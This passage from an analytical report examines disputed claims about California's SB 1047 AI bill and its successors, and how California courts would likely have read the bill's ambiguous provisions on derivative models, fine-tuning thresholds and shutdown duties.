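The Chamber's description was false according to the bill's text. The Division would have had no power to give companies orders or fine them, and a small startup without a covered model would not have owed a developer's penalty. The warning about companies leaving was a prediction, and the question included no opposing view.

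AIPI's description was closer to the bill but also contained a disputed claim. It mentioned liability only after a catastrophe, repeating Wiener's error from July. The bill's text at the time let the state seek penalties before anyone was hurt. The description also omitted the shutdown duty and the yearly certification under penalty of perjury, the two provisions that opponents attacked most. A question that included them might have found less support, though these results don't show how much less.

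### The claims in 2025 and 2026

After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulation, wrote to Pelosi and other members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047. According to MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the group asked them to lead on the parts of the bill they had said they supported, such as whistleblower protections.

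Several of the old claims did not apply to SB 53, because Wiener left out the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing dangerous models. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported in 2025 that opponents' complaints had shifted to match the new bill. Although the newsletter had earlier investigated the misleading claims about SB 1047, this article repeated a version of one, describing that bill's most controversial provision as "holding companies liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models". That is closer to the critics' account than to the text, which made developers liable for breaking their own duties.

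The claim about startups also returned. In August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Newsom not to approve AI rules that would push startups out of California. He did not name SB 53, whose heaviest duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

By the time of SB 53, legislative staff expected some positions to be outdated. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the bill's supporters and opponents in its analysis, but warned that some might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before.

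In New York, the same dispute arose over the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that large fines for minor technical breaches could endanger smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the bill, replied that he had written it so that it would not apply to smaller companies. The version the legislature passed imposed duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. As with SB 1047, this excluded nearly every startup, but not a young company with enough money to train frontier models.

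## When a disputed claim was a fair reading of unclear drafting

Some disputed claims about SB 1047 were not clearly right or wrong, because careful readers could interpret the bill's wording in two ways. No court ever interpreted the bill, so the best test of such a claim is how a California judge would probably have read it.

### How a California court reads a statute

Judges start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in the context of the whole statute. If only one reasonable meaning is left, they normally stop there. If two are left, they consider the law's purpose, its history (earlier drafts and committee analyses) and the practical results of each reading. They avoid readings that make some words pointless or lead to absurd results.

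Section 1858 of California's Code of Civil Procedure bars judges from inserting what the Legislature left out of a law or removing what it put in. The courts have made rare exceptions for obvious drafting mistakes. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the California Supreme Court interpreted a voter initiative on the insanity defence that, read literally, required defendants to prove both that they did not understand what they were doing and that they could not tell right from wrong. The court decided that "and" was a mistake and read it as "or".

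California's Penal Code requires courts to follow the "fair import" of its terms rather than read them strictly in the defendant's favour. Defendants get the benefit of the doubt only when two reasonable readings are about equally strong. These rules would have applied to the bill's perjury clause.

An AI company could not have counted on courts to read SB 1047's unclear terms narrowly just because it faced a penalty of 10 percent of its computing cost. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), the Attorney General sued faucet makers under a law against putting toxic chemicals into a "source of drinking water". The California Supreme Court held that the phrase could include a household faucet. It read the law broadly because the law protected the public, even though violators faced civil penalties.

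### The liberal construction clause

Section 7 of the bill's 5 June text also instructed judges that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The California Legislature kept the sentence unchanged as Section 7 of the enrolled bill.

Such clauses are common in California statutes. They can lead a judge to choose one of two readings that the words allow, but they don't let a judge adopt a reading that the words rule out. In *Meyer v. Sprint Spectrum* (2009), the California Supreme Court refused to let customers sue under a consumer law over contract terms that had not harmed them, because the law required damage, despite a similar clause.

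SB 1047's liberal-construction clause could not have turned a $20 million model into a covered model, since even a liberal reading of "exceeds one hundred million dollars" does not include $20 million. The clause would have mattered for vaguer phrases such as "mass casualties" and harms of "comparable severity", where critics who expected broad readings had a better argument than supporters usually admitted.

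The clause could even have supported critics' reading of the shutdown duty, whose wording was ambiguous until August, because requiring developers to be able to stop more copies arguably serves safety better. But the Legislature also declared that the state should keep AI innovation and computing power accessible to academic researchers and startups, and a company could have asked a judge to read the bill liberally to serve that purpose too.

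### Ball and Mowshowitz on how to read a bill

In February 2024, Dean Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz argued publicly about how to read SB 1047. Ball had warned that the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models. Mowshowitz objected that critics of AI regulation always take a "maximalist anti-realist reading" of a proposal and then assume that officials will enforce every word. He wrote that real laws don't work that way, and that everyone would be in jail within a week if they did.

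Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that he was assuming officials would, or at least could, enforce the bill "more or less to its letter". He saw no other practical way to analyse a new law on a subject with little case law. He said that federal agencies had spent two decades stretching old statutes, and that a company may go bankrupt while waiting for a court to narrow a broad one. He added that if enforcement depends on officials' discretion, it matters who the officials are, and that changes with elections.

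Ball's method worked well for the duties a company had before training. Mowshowitz had written that he saw no precautionary rule at that stage, and that a company unable to show in advance that its model was safe could certify it afterwards. Ball answered by quoting the bill's list of duties, which included cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and following all the official guidance. He was right, and he had a stronger case than he made, because he quoted only three of the nine items and summarised the rest as "much more". The ninth item in the California Legislature's February text required developers to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained, which is about as close to a precautionary rule as the bill ever came.

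His method failed on perjury, because a literal reading of a bill has to include the existing statutes that define its terms.

Ball did not apply his method consistently either. He had left the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence out of his first article because he expected courts to narrow it, which was the kind of prediction about judges that Mowshowitz was making. As a result, Ball did not raise the concern that Y Combinator raised four months later, that the bill might reach ordinary software.

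Mowshowitz's method guards well against absurd conclusions, but he combined how a judge would interpret the words with whether a prosecutor or the Attorney General would bring a case. These questions are better kept separate, because only the first determines whether a claim is a fair reading. Even a correct prediction that nobody would sue doesn't make a criticism of the text false. A company's lawyers also have to advise on what the bill requires, whoever holds office.

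Looking at the models of early 2024 also could not show how many companies the bill would eventually affect, because its performance test for covered models was fixed at 2024 levels. Mowshowitz argued that no existing open model was affected and that only firms such as Meta and Mistral might need to worry. Ball replied that he was concerned about the coming years, and that Mistral was a French startup less than a year old, probably with fewer than 50 employees.

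### Retraining without limit

Ball and Mowshowitz both had trouble with the February text's definition of a "derivative model". It covered any derivative of another AI model, including a "modified or unmodified copy", and excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. Ball pointed out that someone who fine-tunes Meta's Llama has trained it independently of Meta but has not made an entirely independent model. He called the wording ambiguous, noted that he was not a lawyer, and accepted Mowshowitz's reading for the sake of argument.

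The bigger problem was that the definition set no limit on how much retraining a derivative could involve. The California Legislature's 8 April text had the same gap, as this example shows:

1. A company trains a covered model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights.
2. A second company downloads the model and trains it with another 10^27 FLOP, five times the original amount.
3. The result is still a modified copy, and nobody trained it "entirely independently", so it is a derivative.
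4. The duties before training applied only to a covered model "that is not a derivative model", so the second company has none of them.
5. Before release, the duty to put safeguards in place fell on the developer of the "nonderivative version", which is the first company.

The first company would therefore have been responsible for a model to which it had contributed a sixth of the computing power. The literal wording could have had an odder result if the original model was small and harmless. The April definition of "developer" included anyone who created an AI model, whether or not the model was covered, so the small model's creator could have had to put safeguards in place before someone else released a far more powerful system built on it. A judge would almost certainly have rejected that result. California's Civil Code includes the maxim that the law never requires impossibilities, and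 the creator might not have known that the other model existed.

The gap for the second company would have been harder for a court to close. The Legislature had expressly included modified copies as derivatives and had excluded only *entirely* independent training. A judge could have said that a model with five-sixths of its training from a new company is not a "derivative" in the ordinary sense, but the judge would have had to make up any cut-off between light and heavy retraining, which section 1858 does not allow.

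Critics claimed that the original developer could remain responsible for a model even after someone else had heavily retrained it, which was a fair reading of the bill's text. But the bill required the developer to provide only "reasonable safeguards", so it would not have been automatically liable.

The strongest evidence that the reading was fair is that Mowshowitz, a leading supporter of the bill, shared it. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he wrote that the biggest problem with the earlier version was that it could have made anyone who released open weights fully liable for "future unrelated models" built on top of theirs. He had proposed a fix much like the 25 percent limit on fine-tuning that the Assembly adopted on 5 June.

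In the example, the second company used 500 percent of the original computing power, so its model would no longer have been a derivative. But nobody could apply the 25 percent rule without knowing how much computing power the original developer had used. Mowshowitz noted that the bill now required developers to give people who fine-tuned their models enough information to work this out.

Two weeks later, a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP replaced the percentage, which avoided that problem but also shifted responsibility. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model that someone else trained with 10^27 FLOP, using another 5 × 10^25. The added compute is 5 percent of the original, so the fine-tuned model was a derivative under the 5 June text. From 20 June it was a new covered model, and the company that fine-tuned it had a developer's duties.

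### The $10 million slip

The August amendments introduced a different flaw into the same definition, and it was still there when the bill reached the governor. In July, derivatives included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as Foley & Lardner told clients. There was no minimum, so a $300 fine-tuning job counted. When the Assembly added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning in August, it put the same words into the definition of a derivative.

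In the California Legislature's enrolled text, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this covers only fine-tuning that stays within the FLOP limit and also costs more than $10 million. The other three items in the definition don't resolve this, because they cover unmodified copies, copies with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning", and copies combined with other software.

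The table applies the definition to four fine-tuning jobs on a covered model, at the earlier worked example's price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Computing power added | Cost | Literal result | Result according to the bill's defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $14,000 | Not a derivative | Original developer responsible |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $7 million | Not a derivative | Original developer responsible |
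| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $28 million | Derivative | Original developer responsible |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $56 million | New covered model | Fine-tuner responsible |

Read literally, the wording produces an odd result. The original developer would have had to consider a stranger's $28 million modification as a derivative, but not a $14,000 one that removed the model's safeguards, even though cheap removal of safeguards was one of the main worries of the bill's supporters.

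Summaries of the bill described this clause in several ways, some of them contradictory. Zvi Mowshowitz's guide stated that the original developer was still responsible for fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative as any copy or modified version, with no minimum cost. The law firm Pillsbury also left out the minimum and included any fine-tuned covered model. Inside Global Tech kept the minimum but reversed the other condition, stating that the fine-tuning had to use *at least* 3 × 10^25 FLOP. On that reading, cheap modifications would again fall outside the definition, and the expensive ones that qualified would also be new covered models.

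Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explained that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model was not a developer and had no obligations under the bill. That was correct, but it left open whether the original developer was responsible for the fine-tuned model.

A court would have had good reasons to side with the defenders. The duty to test for later modifications applied however little those modifications cost. The July text had included cheap fine-tuning, and nothing in Calvin's overview of the August changes suggests that the Assembly meant to drop it. The literal reading could also have had an absurd result. Companies usually turn a newly trained model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, often for much less than $10 million. If that step was not part of the original training, the finished chatbot might not have counted as a derivative.

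The instruction to construe the act liberally would have supported the same conclusion. A judge could also have avoided the problem by treating a cheaply fine-tuned copy as a covered model in its own right, since it was still trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But on that reading an unmodified copy would also be a covered model, and the Legislature would have had no need to list such copies as derivatives.

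A company's lawyers would have had a serious counterargument that the final definition excluded cheap fine-tuning. The California Legislature's February definition used "including" before its list of derivatives, which leaves room for others. The final definition uses "means any of the following", and courts usually treat a list introduced by "means" as complete. To include cheap fine-tuning, a judge would have had to ignore the words "exceeds ten million dollars", as the *Skinner* court ignored "and". Judges rarely do that, and only when the drafting mistake is clear.

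The defenders' account was therefore a fair reading of unclear text and would probably have prevailed, but they presented it as what the bill plainly provided. It was also fair to read the clause literally and conclude that cheap fine-tuning produced no derivative. The choice between these readings had limited practical effect, because the duty to test for modifications applied either way. If criminals used a cheaply modified copy in an attack, the state could also have argued that the original covered model had materially enabled the harm.

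### Telling a fair reading from a misreading

A useful first check is whether the person making the claim quotes the words that count against it. Ball quoted the exclusion in the derivative definition and explained how it could be read each way. Andreessen Horowitz quoted only some of the words that counted against its claim about the shutdown duty, leaving out the item on unmodified copies. Such omissions aren't always a sign of bias, since Ball's list of duties before training left out the one that helped his case most.

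It also helps to ask whether a reading works only if other provisions are ignored. The claims that developers could not train without an exemption and that honest mistakes would lead to prison both depend on ignoring them. The retraining problem does not, because the second company would have had no duties before training even if every other section of the April text were applied as written.

This check is less conclusive for the $10 million clause. The literal reading fits badly with the rules on testing for modifications, while the defenders' reading requires ignoring a phrase in the definition. Since each reading conflicts with part of the text, both can be fair.

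Whether people corrected a claim after an amendment is better evidence about them than about the original claim. Someone who wrote in April that heavy retraining left the original developer responsible was right about the April text, even if they never mentioned the June fix. The same claim would have been out of date in July. Ball corrected himself without an amendment prompting it, writing a week after his first article that he should have said the bill threatened new open-source foundation models, the large models that others build on, rather than all new open-source models.

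The amendments are limited evidence that the original drafting was unclear, because legislators also change clear wording. The $100 million floor, for example, replaced a rule that some critics had understood and disliked. But the Assembly did resolve a real ambiguity when it added "controlled by a developer" to the shutdown definition.

Agreement from the other side is usually better evidence, because when people with opposite aims read a sentence the same way, it probably supports that reading. Mowshowitz wanted the bill to pass and had reason to play down the retraining problem, but he read the definition as its critics did and asked for a change. The Senate committee staff who described the shutdown duty as covering all copies were not campaigning against the bill either.
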